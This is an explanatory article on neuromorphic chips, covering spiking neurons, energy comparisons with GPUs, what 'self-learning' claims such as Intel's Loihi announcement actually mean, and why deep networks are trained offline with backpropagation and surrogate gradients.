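# Neuromorphic chips and self-learning hardware: what the claims mean, how on-chip learning differs from deep-learning training, and what continuous learning does to safety

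## What is a neuromorphic chip?

A neuromorphic chip is a processor whose design borrows features of nervous systems. Most such chips contain artificial neurons that stay silent until input arrives, then send brief signals called spikes. Most also keep their memory next to the circuits that compute, whereas an ordinary computer separates the two. Engineers have built these chips since the late 1980s, both to simulate parts of the brain and to run artificial intelligence on very little power. Some neuromorphic chips can adjust the strengths of the connections between their neurons while they run, but the term also covers chips that cannot.

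### Weights, training and inference

A neural network is a calculation made up of many small, similar units called artificial neurons. Suppose a device by a door has to tell a knock from a whistle. Its microphone supplies two numbers, the loudness at low pitch and the loudness at high pitch. One artificial neuron multiplies each number by a weight, adds the two products, and outputs "knock" if the sum is above 0.5 and "whistle" otherwise. With weights of 0.8 and −0.5, a hard knock measuring 1.0 low and 0.2 high gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the output is "knock".

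A muffled knock might measure 0.5 and 0.1. The sum is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, so the output is "whistle". The designers know this is wrong because they have stored the correct answer, called the label, with the recording. Training means changing the weights until the outputs match the labels. If the first weight increases from 0.8 to 1.2, the muffled knock scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, and the network identifies it correctly. It still identifies the hard knock correctly too. Inference means using the network after training. The device applies the weights 1.2 and −0.5 to new sounds without changing either weight.

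Larger networks arrange their neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A large language model has billions of weights and the door device has only two, but training and inference mean the same thing for both. Chip designers usually call a weighted connection a synapse, after the junction between biological neurons, and they describe a chip's size by how many neurons and synapses it has.

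### The spiking neuron

The neuron in the door device has no memory, so the same two numbers always give the same sum. A spiking neuron keeps a value from one moment to the next, so its output depends on what arrived earlier and when. The most widely used version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. *A New Era in Computing* (2026), a review of neuromorphic chips, traces the idea back to a model that Lapicque proposed in 1907.

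Each incoming spike raises the stored value by the weight of the connection it came through. Between spikes the value leaks away towards zero. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike of its own and the value resets. *In-Hardware Learning of Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2021) gives the equation for the neurons on Loihi, a research chip from Intel:

dv/dt = −v/τ + u

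Here v is the stored value, u is the current that incoming spikes produce, and τ sets the speed of the leak (a large τ means a slow one). A digital processor has to advance in steps, and a simple stepwise version of the same rule is

v(t) = λ · v(t−1) + Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(t)

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that remains after one step. The weight of connection i is wᵢ, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if a spike arrived on that connection during step t and 0 otherwise. When v(t) reaches the threshold θ, the neuron spikes and v resets to 0.

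Take a neuron with a single input of weight 0.5, with λ = 0.8 and θ = 1.0:

| Step | Input spike | Left over from the step before | Stored value v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | no | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |
| 3 | yes | 0.32 | 0.82 | none |
| 4 | yes | 0.656 | 1.156 | spike, then v = 0 |
| 5 | no | 0 | 0 | none |

Three input spikes within four steps are enough to make this neuron fire. If spikes came only once every four steps, it would never fire, because the leak would keep the stored value below 0.85. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the timing of the spikes differs.

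*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a processor designed by groups in Dresden and Manchester. Every millisecond or so, a timer starts all the cores. Each core takes the spikes it received during the previous step, looks up which of its neurons they were meant for, and adds the matching weights. It then updates its neurons and sends a small message for each one that crossed its threshold. Under heavy load, some cores can fall out of step with the rest, so the designers do not guarantee that two runs will be identical.

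### Where the energy saving comes from

Event-driven hardware computes only when a spike arrives. Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems in Manchester, told Scallan (*Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, 2026) that his group's systems put processors to sleep when no spikes are arriving.

If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 neurons in the next layer, there are a million weights. A processor that handles the layer as one dense block does a million multiplications per step, including those where the input is zero. If only 20 of the 1,000 neurons spike, an event-driven chip uses 20,000 weights, and it adds them without multiplying because a spike is either present or absent. If all 1,000 neurons spike at every step, most of the saving disappears, and the chip still has to deliver a thousand messages. The case for event-driven hardware therefore depends on sparse activity,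 as when a camera is pointed at an empty corridor.

Neuromorphic chips also differ from conventional computers in where they put memory. In a conventional computer, the weights are stored millimetres to centimetres away from the processor cores (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*), and every transfer between the two takes time and energy. A neuromorphic chip splits its memory into small blocks and puts each block beside the neurons that use it. On SpiNNaker2, for example, every core has its own 128 kilobytes.

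A graphics processing unit (GPU), the standard processor for AI, reduces the work of fetching weights in another way, by processing inputs in batches. It fetches a weight once and applies it to many inputs, perhaps 64 images, so the fetching adds little work per image. Batching suits a data centre with many users, but it is much less suitable for a hearing aid or a drone, where inputs arrive one at a time and the device cannot wait for 63 more. A GPU also gains little when most of the inputs are zero. Scholze and colleagues point out that GPUs are efficient because their workloads are large and regular, and that skipping individual operations on them often saves nothing.

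SpiNNaker2's designers compared their chip with an Nvidia A100 GPU on ordinary, non-spiking network layers, and the results were mixed. For a small layer that processes one input at a time, SpiNNaker2 used 0.064 millijoules and the GPU used 1.332, roughly twenty times as much, but the GPU was nine times faster. For a large layer that multiplies whole matrices, SpiNNaker2 used 17.1 millijoules to the GPU's 4.2 and took about 700 times as long, largely because the data no longer fit in the chip's own memory. A language model with deliberately sparse activity used 65 millijoules per inference on SpiNNaker2 and 1,190 on the A100, but ran eight times slower on SpiNNaker2. All these figures come from the chip's own designers, though they published unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

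Katti and colleagues give SpiNNaker2's efficiency as 6.4 trillion operations per second per watt and conclude that it beats Nvidia's H100 GPU, at 5.65 trillion. But the highest figure that Scholze and colleagues measured on the finished chip is 2.77 trillion. The H100 figure comes from Nvidia's specifications rather than a comparable test, so the two chips can't be compared precisely, but the measured figure doesn't support the claim that SpiNNaker2 is more efficient on dense workloads.

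Memory placement can improve a chip's energy efficiency even without spikes. IBM's NorthPole keeps all its weights on the chip and runs conventional networks. Modha and colleagues (2023) reported in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* that, on a standard image-classification network, NorthPole processed 25 times as many frames per second per watt as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process.

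### From Caltech to the present

The field goes back to the late 1980s, when Carver Mead at the California Institute of Technology proposed using the physics of transistors directly to imitate nerve cells, without a program to calculate what the cells would do. He and Misha Mahowald published a silicon model of early visual processing in 1988, and his 1990 paper "Neuromorphic Electronic Systems" used the new word in its title. For the next two decades, most neuromorphic chips were small and analogue, according to *A New Era in Computing*. Large mixed-signal and fully digital chips appeared only after 2010.

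Much of the money for that change of scale came from DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Its SyNAPSE programme, which aimed to build a computer similar in form and function to a mammalian brain, made its first awards in 2008 to IBM and HRL Laboratories. The acronym stands for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. Neuroscientists call connections "plastic" when they change with experience. IBM's best-known result was TrueNorth, a 2014 chip with a million neurons, 256 million synapses and a power draw of about 65 milliwatts. Its connections did not change with experience, so users trained a network on other machines and loaded the weights onto the chip. In *The Long Arc*, Dharmendra Modha (2026) says his IBM group has received more than $225 million in defence funding since 2008, which paid for work on three chips.

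European groups took other routes. The University of Manchester built SpiNNaker from large numbers of small general-purpose processors, while Heidelberg University stayed closer to Mead's approach by using analogue neurons in BrainScaleS. Intel followed with Loihi, which it announced in 2017 as "self-learning". *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) calls Loihi the first of its kind with a programmable learning engine in every core. The qualifier "of its kind" is needed because much smaller research chips, such as the 256-neuron ROLLS, had already changed their own weights.

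Intel introduced its Loihi 2 chip in September 2021. In 2024, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States received Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 of these chips and 1.15 billion neurons. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger Chinese system, Darwin Monkey, which has over two billion neurons on 960 chips and draws about 2,000 watts.

Neuromorphic chips have not displaced the GPU. Katti and colleagues think they are unlikely to sit beside GPUs in data-centre racks in the near term, and see the best prospects in sensors, small robots and other devices with tight power limits. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reported in December that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture that may be neuromorphic.

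### Digital, mixed-signal and memristor designs

A digital neuromorphic chip holds its weights and stored values as binary numbers and updates them with ordinary logic circuits. TrueNorth, both Loihi chips, SpiNNaker2 and Akida, a commercial chip from BrainChip, all work this way. This lets engineers read a weight out exactly and copy it to another chip without error.

In a mixed-signal chip, each neuron is an analogue circuit. Its stored value is a voltage on a capacitor and its leak is a real current, so the circuit physically follows the neuron equation without a processor calculating each step. Spikes still travel between neurons as digital messages. BrainScaleS-2 is the main current example, and *A New Era in Computing* reports that the BrainScaleS design runs at about a thousand times the speed of biological neurons.

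Memristor designs go further and store each weight as the conductance (the inverse of resistance) of a memristor, a device whose resistance depends on the current or voltage previously applied to it. When a voltage is applied to a memristor, the current that flows equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, so the device multiplies its input by the weight. When many memristors are joined to one wire, their currents add up. The arithmetic therefore happens in the memory, and the weights don't need to move. IBM's HERMES research chip does this with 64 cores of phase-change memory, which stores weights in a material that heat pulses switch between a crystalline and a glassy state. These designs are further from the market than the digital ones, partly because conductances vary between devices and drift over time.

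These chips can also be limited to a few uses. Paul Detterer, an engineer at the research institute imec, says in IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026) that an earlier in-memory design there was very efficient but served one application and was hard to use for anything else. His team switched to placing memory near the processor, which saves less energy but is more flexible. The team's early spiking chips were also impressively efficient but had few applications.

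### Which chips can change their own weights

| Chip | Maker | Type | Scale | Status | Can it change its own weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | IBM | Digital, spiking | 1 million neurons, 256 million synapses | End of life | No |
| NorthPole | IBM | Digital, not spiking | 256 cores, 224 MB of memory on the chip | Research prototype | No |
| Loihi | Intel | Digital, spiking | About 131,000 neurons, 130 million synapses | Research chip, followed by Loihi 2 | Yes, with a learning engine in each core |
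| Loihi 2 | Intel | Digital, spiking | Up to 1 million neurons, 120 million synapses | Research chip, in use in Hala Point | Yes, with programmable rules |
| SpiNNaker2 | TU Dresden and University of Manchester | Digital, general-purpose cores | 152 cores, over 150,000 neurons | On sale through SpiNNcloud; about 35,000 chips installed in Dresden | Yes, in software |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Heidelberg University | Mixed-signal, spiking | 512 neurons | Research platform | Yes, with processors on the chip |
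| Akida | BrainChip | Digital, spiking | Single chip at milliwatt power | Commercial product | Yes |

Whether NorthPole counts as neuromorphic is debatable. It has no spiking neurons, and the argument for including it is that it mixes memory with computation. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) used 288 NorthPole cards to serve language models of up to 70 billion weights, all trained elsewhere.

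TrueNorth is one of several spiking chips that cannot learn on the device. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) lists TrueNorth and the Chinese Tianjic chip as inference only, and *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) adds NeuronFlow to the chips that must be trained elsewhere. The 2026 survey lists Akida among the chips that can be trained on the device. BrainChip still markets Akida, most recently for spacecraft. Tapson (2026) argues in *Heterogeneous Computing in Space* that power and bandwidth are too scarce on spacecraft to rely on conventional processing alone.

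A "yes" in the last column means only that the hardware permits the function. Some weights in the network may still be fixed, and the function may not be switched on. For example, SpiNNaker2's cores can run almost any learning rule that a programmer writes for them, but the standard Python software for spiking networks on the chip sets up connections with fixed weights.

Scholze and colleagues demonstrated gesture recognition from an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. They trained the network on conventional hardware in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning toolkit, then rounded the weights to lower precision and loaded them onto the chip, where the weights stayed fixed. The demonstration used event-driven neurons and memory beside computation. The network's 7,859 neurons recognised 92.04% of gestures from one second of input, compared with 94.0% in PyTorch from the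 full recordings of about six seconds. The team raised voltage and clock speed only on the cores that were receiving many spikes, which used 28% less energy than running every core at full speed.

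## What do claims of a "self-learning" chip mean?

When a manufacturer calls a chip "self-learning", it usually means that the chip's circuits can change a network's weights while the network runs. People still choose the rule for those changes, and they often supply the correct answers and train most of the network on other machines beforehand. How much the chip does by itself varies a lot, and announcements rarely make it clear.

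### Intel's announcement of Loihi

Intel introduced Loihi on 25 September 2017 with an opinion piece, *Intel's New Self-Learning Chip Promises to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Mayberry, managing director of its research division, Intel Labs. Mayberry (2017) wrote that the chip "gets smarter over time" and needs no traditional training. He also reported a million-fold improvement in learning and energy use up to 1,000 times lower. Outside researchers could not yet check these claims because Intel did not plan to share the chip with universities until the first half of 2018.

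Mayberry gave no before-and-after score to show what "smarter" means. His most concrete example is a heart monitor that takes readings after jogging, after a meal and before bed, works out what is normal for that person, and flags anything that doesn't match. This is a reasonable use for an adaptive chip. But the monitor only gets better at describing one person's heartbeat, and an engineer has decided in advance that unusual patterns should trigger an alarm. If the monitor kept adapting while a disease slowly changed the heartbeat, it might come to treat the diseased pattern as normal.

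The technical list at the end of the same piece is more precise than the prose. There Mayberry wrote that each core's learning engine "can be programmed" to change the network during operation. Intel (2019) similarly described Loihi to researchers as having a "programmable learning architecture". *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020) gives the general form of the rules that the engine accepts, in which each weight change is a sum of products and the programmer picks what goes into the products. For example, the programmer could write a rule that adds 0.1 × (recent activity of the sending neuron) × (recent activity of the receiving neuron) to a weight, and the chip would calculate each change from that rule.

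Mayberry's claim about traditional training is true of what the hardware permits. Loihi can update weights from data as they arrive, without a separate training run in a data centre. But he also wrote that the chip "combines training and inference", so training still happens, but on the chip. The kinds of learning he listed include supervised learning, which needs correct answers from outside. Six months later, Chit-Kwan Lin and other Intel researchers explained in the magazine Computer (2018) how to build and train a network on Loihi to read handwritten digits.

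Many of Loihi's users still trained neural networks in the traditional way, on ordinary processors with recorded datasets, and then loaded them onto the chip. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) surveyed results from Intel Labs and its partners, and much of the deep-learning work it covered used this method. In the demonstrations where the chip itself did this kind of learning, it trained only a single layer. A year later, *Sequence Learning and Consolidation on Loihi using On-chip Plasticity* (Lindsey and Aimone, 2022) still described on-chip learning after deployment as a relatively little-studied problem.

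Mayberry's million-fold figure means that Loihi needs a millionth as many total operations as "other typical spiking neural nets" to reach a given accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. It does not mean that Loihi learned a million times faster than a deep-learning system, or from a millionth of the examples. Mayberry did not name the other networks or the accuracy level, so readers can't tell from his text whether the ratio is so large because the new method was very good or because the old ones were very inefficient. He said only that Loihi uses "many fewer resources" than deep learning on the same task, and gave no number.

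The energy claim has a different baseline. Mayberry wrote that Loihi is up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than the general-purpose computing that typical training systems require. "Up to" makes this a best case, and he named neither the task nor the processor. The supercomputing site TOP500 repeated the number but dropped "up to" and the reference to training, comparing Loihi only with "a general-purpose computer".

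*Loihi* (2018), Intel's technical paper on the chip, reports a similar number, an advantage of more than 1,000 times over an ordinary processor (CPU), but in energy-delay product, which is the energy used multiplied by the time taken. A chip that used a fortieth of the energy and took a twenty-fifth of the time would have a 1,000-fold advantage. The task was LASSO, a statistical method that explains data with as few components as possible. The network solves it by settling into a stable state, using weights that the programmers set beforehand. Mayberry's figure may or may not have come from this result, which concerns speed and energy use, not learning. By 2021, Davies and colleagues were reporting that conventional feedforward deep networks gained little if anything from running on Loihi, while some networks designed around spikes gained a great deal.

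### Where, when and how a chip learns

The phrase "self-learning" combines three choices that engineers can make separately. They can compute weight updates on the chip that runs the network or somewhere else. They can make the updates before or during the system's use. They can use backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the whole network, or a local rule, which uses only information available at the connection being changed.

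Most of the examples below come from the survey by Davies and colleagues. The last comes from *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), a study of a network that adds new categories as they appear in its input.

| Example | Where | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture recognition on Loihi | Conventional computer | Before use | Backpropagation |
| Adding new gestures to a pre-trained network | Loihi | During use | Local rule driven by errors, last layer only |
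| Robot-arm controller that adjusts to a heavy load | Loihi, or a CPU in a comparison version | During use | Local rule driven by errors |
| Finding the shortest route through a network of points | Loihi | During use | Local rule that sets weights to zero |
| Full learning rule for new categories | Simulation of the network | As data arrive | Local rule |

The researchers also ran the robot arm's learning rule on a CPU. The CPU version was much less efficient, but it could adapt too. A system can therefore learn during use without a neuromorphic chip, and the safety questions about such learning apply with or without one.

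Other combinations are possible. A manufacturer could train a network on the chip in the factory, using a stored dataset, and switch the learning engine off before sale. All of the learning would be on-chip, but the customer would receive a frozen model. A delivery robot could instead send its data to a server every few minutes and receive new weights. Its behaviour would keep changing during use, although its chip never computed an update.

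The line between backpropagation and local rules is less sharp than the other two, and learning on a neuromorphic chip can be closely related to ordinary deep learning. At the last layer of a network, the error is the difference between the output and the correct answer, so there is nothing to pass backwards. The update that backpropagation would make there depends on the activity of the sending neuron, the receiving neuron's error, and how strongly that neuron responds to a small change in its input. If the chip can deliver the error to the receiving neuron, all of this is available locally. *On-chip Few-shot Learning with Surrogate Gradient Descent on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2019) describes this kind of learning on Loihi. It needs a separate error value for each neuron, but a Loihi core can hold 1,024 neurons and has only four reward variables, so the researchers had to devise a workaround.

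The route-finding example shows that a chip can change its own weights without learning anything in the everyday sense. Each neuron represents a point on a map, and the delay on each connection represents the length of the path between two points. A spike starts at the destination and spreads outward in a wave. When the wave first reaches a neuron, the rule sets the weight of the connection it arrived on to zero and leaves the connection in the opposite direction unchanged. Once the wave reaches the starting point, an ordinary processor follows the remaining nonzero weights to read the shortest route. The changes are all local and happen on the chip during use, but they only record the result of one search and do not make the chip any better at the next one.

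### Later announcements

Intel (2024) was more careful when it announced Hala Point, writing that the system's capabilities "could enable future real-time continuous learning" in applications including large language models. It described neuromorphic language models that learn continuously as still in research, and said they could save gigawatt-hours by removing the need for periodic retraining. Intel did not claim that Hala Point had trained or updated a language model.

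Intel had measured an efficiency of more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt on "conventional deep neural networks". According to a footnote, the test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons each, and its input was random noise. Noise is suitable for a speed test but contains nothing to learn, so the figure measures inference.

The network was also very sparse. Engineers had removed nine out of ten connections, and only about 10% of the neurons were active at a time, leaving roughly 1% of the full network's multiplications. Intel gives the system's peak as 20 quadrillion operations per second, but the same release gives the actual processing rates as over 380 trillion synapses and over 240 trillion neuron operations per second, which together are about 3% of the peak. The peak figure therefore probably includes many operations that the system skips, although Intel doesn't explain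 how it counted.

Universities also make such claims. *Revealing Brain-Inspired Hardware That Learns in Real Time Using Light and Timing*, a sponsored article in Times Higher Education (June 2026), describes work at Hanyang University in South Korea. According to the article, Seyong Oh's team connected light-sensitive artificial synapses to analogue neuron circuits on a circuit board. An electrical signal represents the sending neuron and a light signal represents the receiving one, and the time between them determines whether the connection becomes stronger or weaker. The title of the underlying paper, published in *Advanced Materials* in December 2025, describes the work only as a "board-level hardware implementation" of a timing-dependent spiking network.

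The synapses physically change, so the hardware does learn. The article's accuracy figure, over 90% on MNIST, needs more caution. The team obtained it "using experimentally extracted parameters", which normally means researchers measured the devices and put the measurements into a software model. If so, the model rather than the board classified the digits. The result also held only when the ratio of strengthening to weakening exceeded 1.25, so someone had to choose or tune the devices to reach that ratio.

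The gap between headline and device is even larger in 24tv.ua's *Ученые создали наночип, который учится так же, как человеческий мозг* ("Scientists have created a nanochip that learns just like the human brain"). Physicists in Würzburg and Dresden had made a single component from two oxides, lanthanum aluminate and strontium titanate. Current passing through it shifts oxygen atoms, which changes its resistance. Depending on how the researchers connect it, it can act as a transistor, a memristor or a capacitor with a memory. The component could be useful in a learning machine, but on its own it has no task, no network and nothing that defines a right answer. According to the article, the work is a laboratory proof of concept, with tests of durability and stability still to come.

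### Reports of an Intel "Loihi 3"

Early in 2026, several web pages reported that Intel had released a third Loihi chip. TokenRing's *The Brain-Like Revolution* (2026) described a chip with eight million neurons, 64 billion synapses and a peak power draw of about 1.2 watts, whose improved on-chip learning would let robots adapt to a shifting load without retraining in the cloud. Machine Herald's *Neuromorphic Computing Crosses the Production Threshold* (2026) repeated the specifications in March.

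No known Intel document confirms the chip. In July 2026, Intel's research page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, still presented Loihi 2 and the systems built from it and named no later chip. The newest neuromorphic chip that Intel itself has clearly announced is Loihi 2, which it introduced as a "research chip".

The reports are also weak sources. TokenRing sells AI workflow software, and its article cites no Intel document. TokenRing's *The Brain-Inspired Revolution* (2026) placed a "commercial release" in the week of 21 January, while another article by TokenRing (2026) put it in early January. The byline on the Machine Herald article names a language model, Claude Opus 4.6.

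The specifications do not fit together either. Both outlets call the chip an eightfold increase over Loihi 2. Eight million neurons would be eight times Loihi 2's one million, but 64 billion synapses would be more than 500 times its 120 million. Two such chips would have as many synapses as all 1,152 chips in Hala Point, which total 128 billion. Even at one bit per synapse, 64 billion synapses would fill 8 gigabytes, about 36 times NorthPole's on-chip memory. Sharing weights between connections could reduce that, but neither article mentions it. Loihi 2 already had graded spikes, which carry a number instead of a bare signal, though Machine Herald presents them as what most sets Loihi 3 apart from its predecessors.

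Intel is still interested in the field. Liang (2026), in *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs*, reported in November that Intel's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, had put neuromorphic computing on the company's technology roadmap. Intel's chief executive uses the brain's power consumption of 20 watts as his benchmark for the long-term project that Peddie reported. Intel may have an unannounced successor to Loihi 2, but the published specifications of "Loihi 3" are not evidence of one.

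### Questions to ask about a claim

Six questions clear up most of the confusion.

1. Which weights change? In the gesture example, only the last layer learned on the chip. The earlier layers act as a feature extractor, which turns the camera's signals into a description for the last layer to classify. If two gestures look the same in that description, no amount of learning in the last layer will separate them.

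2. Who wrote the rule? On Loihi, the user does. The same chip can behave quite differently under two rules, so a result obtained with one of them says little about "the chip" in general.

3. Who supplies the labels or the reward? To learn a new gesture under an error-driven rule, the system needs someone to tell it which gesture it is seeing. Mayberry's heart monitor could manage without labels, but then it would only know which heartbeats are common, and a common heartbeat need not be a healthy one.

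4. What did the developers train beforehand? A device that picks up a new gesture after a few examples may be relying on a long period of offline training with other gestures. That is a sensible way to build it. It does mean that the few examples are not the whole cost of the learning, and that the device may do much worse on something unlike its original training data.

5. When does learning stop? In the Loihi 2 study, the chip stores a prototype, or typical example, for each new category. It does so by copying the features of one input into a neuron's weights, once, and it leaves them alone after that. The full rule, which goes on adjusting the prototypes, ran only in simulation. Both versions might earn the label "continual learning", but only one of them keeps revising what it has stored.

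6. What is the baseline? Davies and colleagues describe a machine with 768 Loihi chips that searches a database for the closest match to a query. Its energy-delay product was 685 times better than that of a CPU doing the same brute-force calculation. Against the best specialised search methods, the machine offered a good combination of speed, power and accuracy, but on each of those measures taken singly the researchers could find a method that beat it.

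## How are deep networks usually trained, and why does learning stop before use?

Developers usually train a deep network on a large set of stored examples, using backpropagation to work out how each weight should change. Once the network performs well enough, they stop changing the weights and release it as a frozen model. They treat most spiking networks the same way, including those that run on neuromorphic chips. They stop training before release partly because training needs far more memory and arithmetic than a small device usually has, and partly because a network that no longer changes is much easier to test.

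### Loss, gradient descent and backpropagation

In the door device, it was easy to guess which weight to change and by how much. A network with millions of weights needs a procedure, and the procedure starts with a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

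new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The learning rate η is a small number that the developers choose.

Suppose a network has two neurons in a row, and each only multiplies its input by one weight. The input x is 1, and the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4. The first neuron outputs h = w₁ · x = 0.5, and the second outputs y = w₂ · h = 0.2. The correct answer, or target, is 1. The loss, defined here as half the squared error, is ½ × (0.2 − 1)² = 0.32.

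Backpropagation starts at the output and works back. The loss changes with y at a rate of y − 1 = −0.8, so raising the output would lower the loss. Since y = w₂ · h, the gradient for w₂ is −0.8 × h = −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The weight w₁ affects the output only through w₂, so its gradient is −0.8 × w₂ × x = −0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.32. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update gives:

| | Before | Gradient | After |
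|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | −0.32 | 0.532 |
| w₂ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.44 |
| Output | 0.2 | | about 0.234 |
| Loss | 0.32 | | about 0.293 |

The output is still far from 1. Ten updates bring it to about 0.66, and it passes 0.9 on the eighteenth.

The update of w₁ depends on w₂, the weight of a different connection. If w₂ were −0.4, the output would be −0.2, the gradient for w₁ would be −1.2 × −0.4 = 0.48, and w₁ would decrease to 0.452 instead of increasing. The first neuron would still receive 1 and send 0.5. Nothing at the first connection shows which way its weight should move, so the update is not local.

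Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, give the general formula. For a connection from neuron j to neuron i, it amounts to

gradient = δᵢ · yⱼ, with δᵢ = σ′(aᵢ) · Σₖ δₖ · wₖᵢ

yⱼ is the output of the sending neuron j, and δᵢ is the receiving neuron i's share of the error. The factor σ′(aᵢ) measures how strongly neuron i responds to a small change in its total input aᵢ. The sum runs over every neuron k that neuron i sends its output to, and wₖᵢ is the weight of that connection.

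Developers could estimate gradients without backpropagation by changing one weight at a time slightly and running the network again to measure the change in loss. For a million weights, that would take a million runs per update. Backpropagation gets every gradient from one forward and one backward pass, because it uses the errors computed for each layer to work out the errors for the layer before it. The backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to *On-Device Training of Fully Quantized Deep Neural Networks on Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2024).

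### Why this is awkward on a small device

The gradient for w₂ used the value h = 0.5, so the network had to keep h until the backward pass. The same goes for every layer's outputs, called activations. During inference, a device can discard a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. *NeuroFlux* (2024) reports that training MobileNet, a compact image-recognition network, on 256 images at a time takes 830 megabytes for activations, while inference fits in under 35. A typical microcontroller, a small processor found in appliances and sensors, has between a few hundred kilobytes and a few megabytes of fast memory, according to *TrainDeeploy* (2026).

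Training also usually needs more precise numbers than inference. An 8-bit weight between −1 and 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008. The update of 0.032 in the example would equal four steps, but an update of 0.002 would round to zero, and the weight would never change, however often the device repeated the update.

Developers normally average the gradients over a batch of examples before they change the weights. This reduces the influence of single unusual examples and keeps a GPU busy, but the device has to hold activations for the whole batch. *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (2024) reports that with only 16 images per batch, the activations of ResNet50, a widely used image network, take up 13.9 times as much memory as its weights. Small batches save memory but slow down training on parallel hardware. *NeuroFlux* reports that another image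 network took over nine times as long to train with batches of 4 as with batches of 256.

A sensor that has to learn from one sample at a time may lose more speed than accuracy. *Low-Energy On-Device Personalization for MCUs* (2024) reported similar accuracy for a microcontroller that learned from single images and a GPU that used batches of 128. But the test trained only the final classifier, on 1,480 pictures of pets, so the result may not hold for training a whole deep network.

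The order of the data matters too. Developers shuffle their examples so that each batch contains a mixture, and they go through the whole set many times because each update moves the weights only slightly. A device by a door gets sounds in whatever order they happen, so it might pick up forty whistles and then a single knock. If it updates after every sound, the run of whistles can undo some of what it had learned about knocks. To shuffle or repeat the examples, the device would have to store them. If the examples were images, an uncompressed colour image of 128 by 128 pixels would take 48 kilobytes, so a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory could hold five and almost nothing else. Someone would also have to label the examples.

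### Training a spiking network with a substitute slope

Spiking networks are harder to train this way because backpropagation relies on how a neuron's output responds to a small change in its input, and a spiking neuron's output usually doesn't change at all. The neuron from the first section, with a threshold of 1.0 and a leak factor of 0.8, had a stored value of 0.82 at step 3 and didn't fire. Increasing its weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the stored value to 0.984, which is still too low, but at a weight of 0.61 the neuron fires. The slope of its output is therefore zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold, so gradient descent can't determine how to adjust the weight.

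The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The neuron still fires or stays silent as before, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve in place of the true slope. One common choice is

slope = 1 / (1 + k · |v − θ|)²

where v is the stored value, θ is the threshold and k sets how quickly the slope falls away from the threshold. With k = 10, the slope is about 0.13 at step 3, where v is 0.82, and about 0.02 at step 2, where v is 0.40. Weights that nearly made the neuron fire therefore change more than weights that came nowhere near. The substitute slope is an invention, so the resulting gradient is only approximate. Neftci and colleagues concluded from the networks trained up to 2019 that success doesn't depend much on the exact curve.

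Some methods also use the smooth curve in the forward pass. The network then trains with neurons that can output values such as 0.4, while neurons on the chip can output only 0 or 1. *Sharpness-Aware Surrogate Training for On-Sensor Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this mismatch builds up across time steps and layers and lowers accuracy on the device.

Timing is the other complication. The stored value of 0.82 at step 3 contained 0.5 from the new spike and 0.32 left over from the spike at step 1, so the weight change for an error at step 3 has to account for both spikes. Backpropagation through time handles this by treating each time step as an extra layer that shares the same weights. It runs the network forward through all the steps, then passes the errors back from the last step to the first and adds up each weight's gradients.

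To do that, it has to store the state of every neuron at every step. A network of 1,000 neurons running for one second in one-millisecond steps produces a million values. At four bytes each, they take 4 megabytes, about 30 times the memory of one SpiNNaker2 core. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the network would need 40 megabytes.

Pagkalos and Poirazi (2026), in *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks*, compared backpropagation through time with their own method, which is still a form of backpropagation but stores only a count of each neuron's spikes over a longer window. When they divided a 50-millisecond presentation of a handwritten digit into 2,000 steps, backpropagation through time used 21.7 times as much memory and took about three times as long, with no clear gain in accuracy. It was also less stable in networks whose neurons feed back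 into one another. Across their main tests on spoken words, 41 of its 400 training runs broke down, compared with none for the new method. The researchers deliberately left out the refinements that specialists add to get the best results, so other teams may do better with backpropagation through time.

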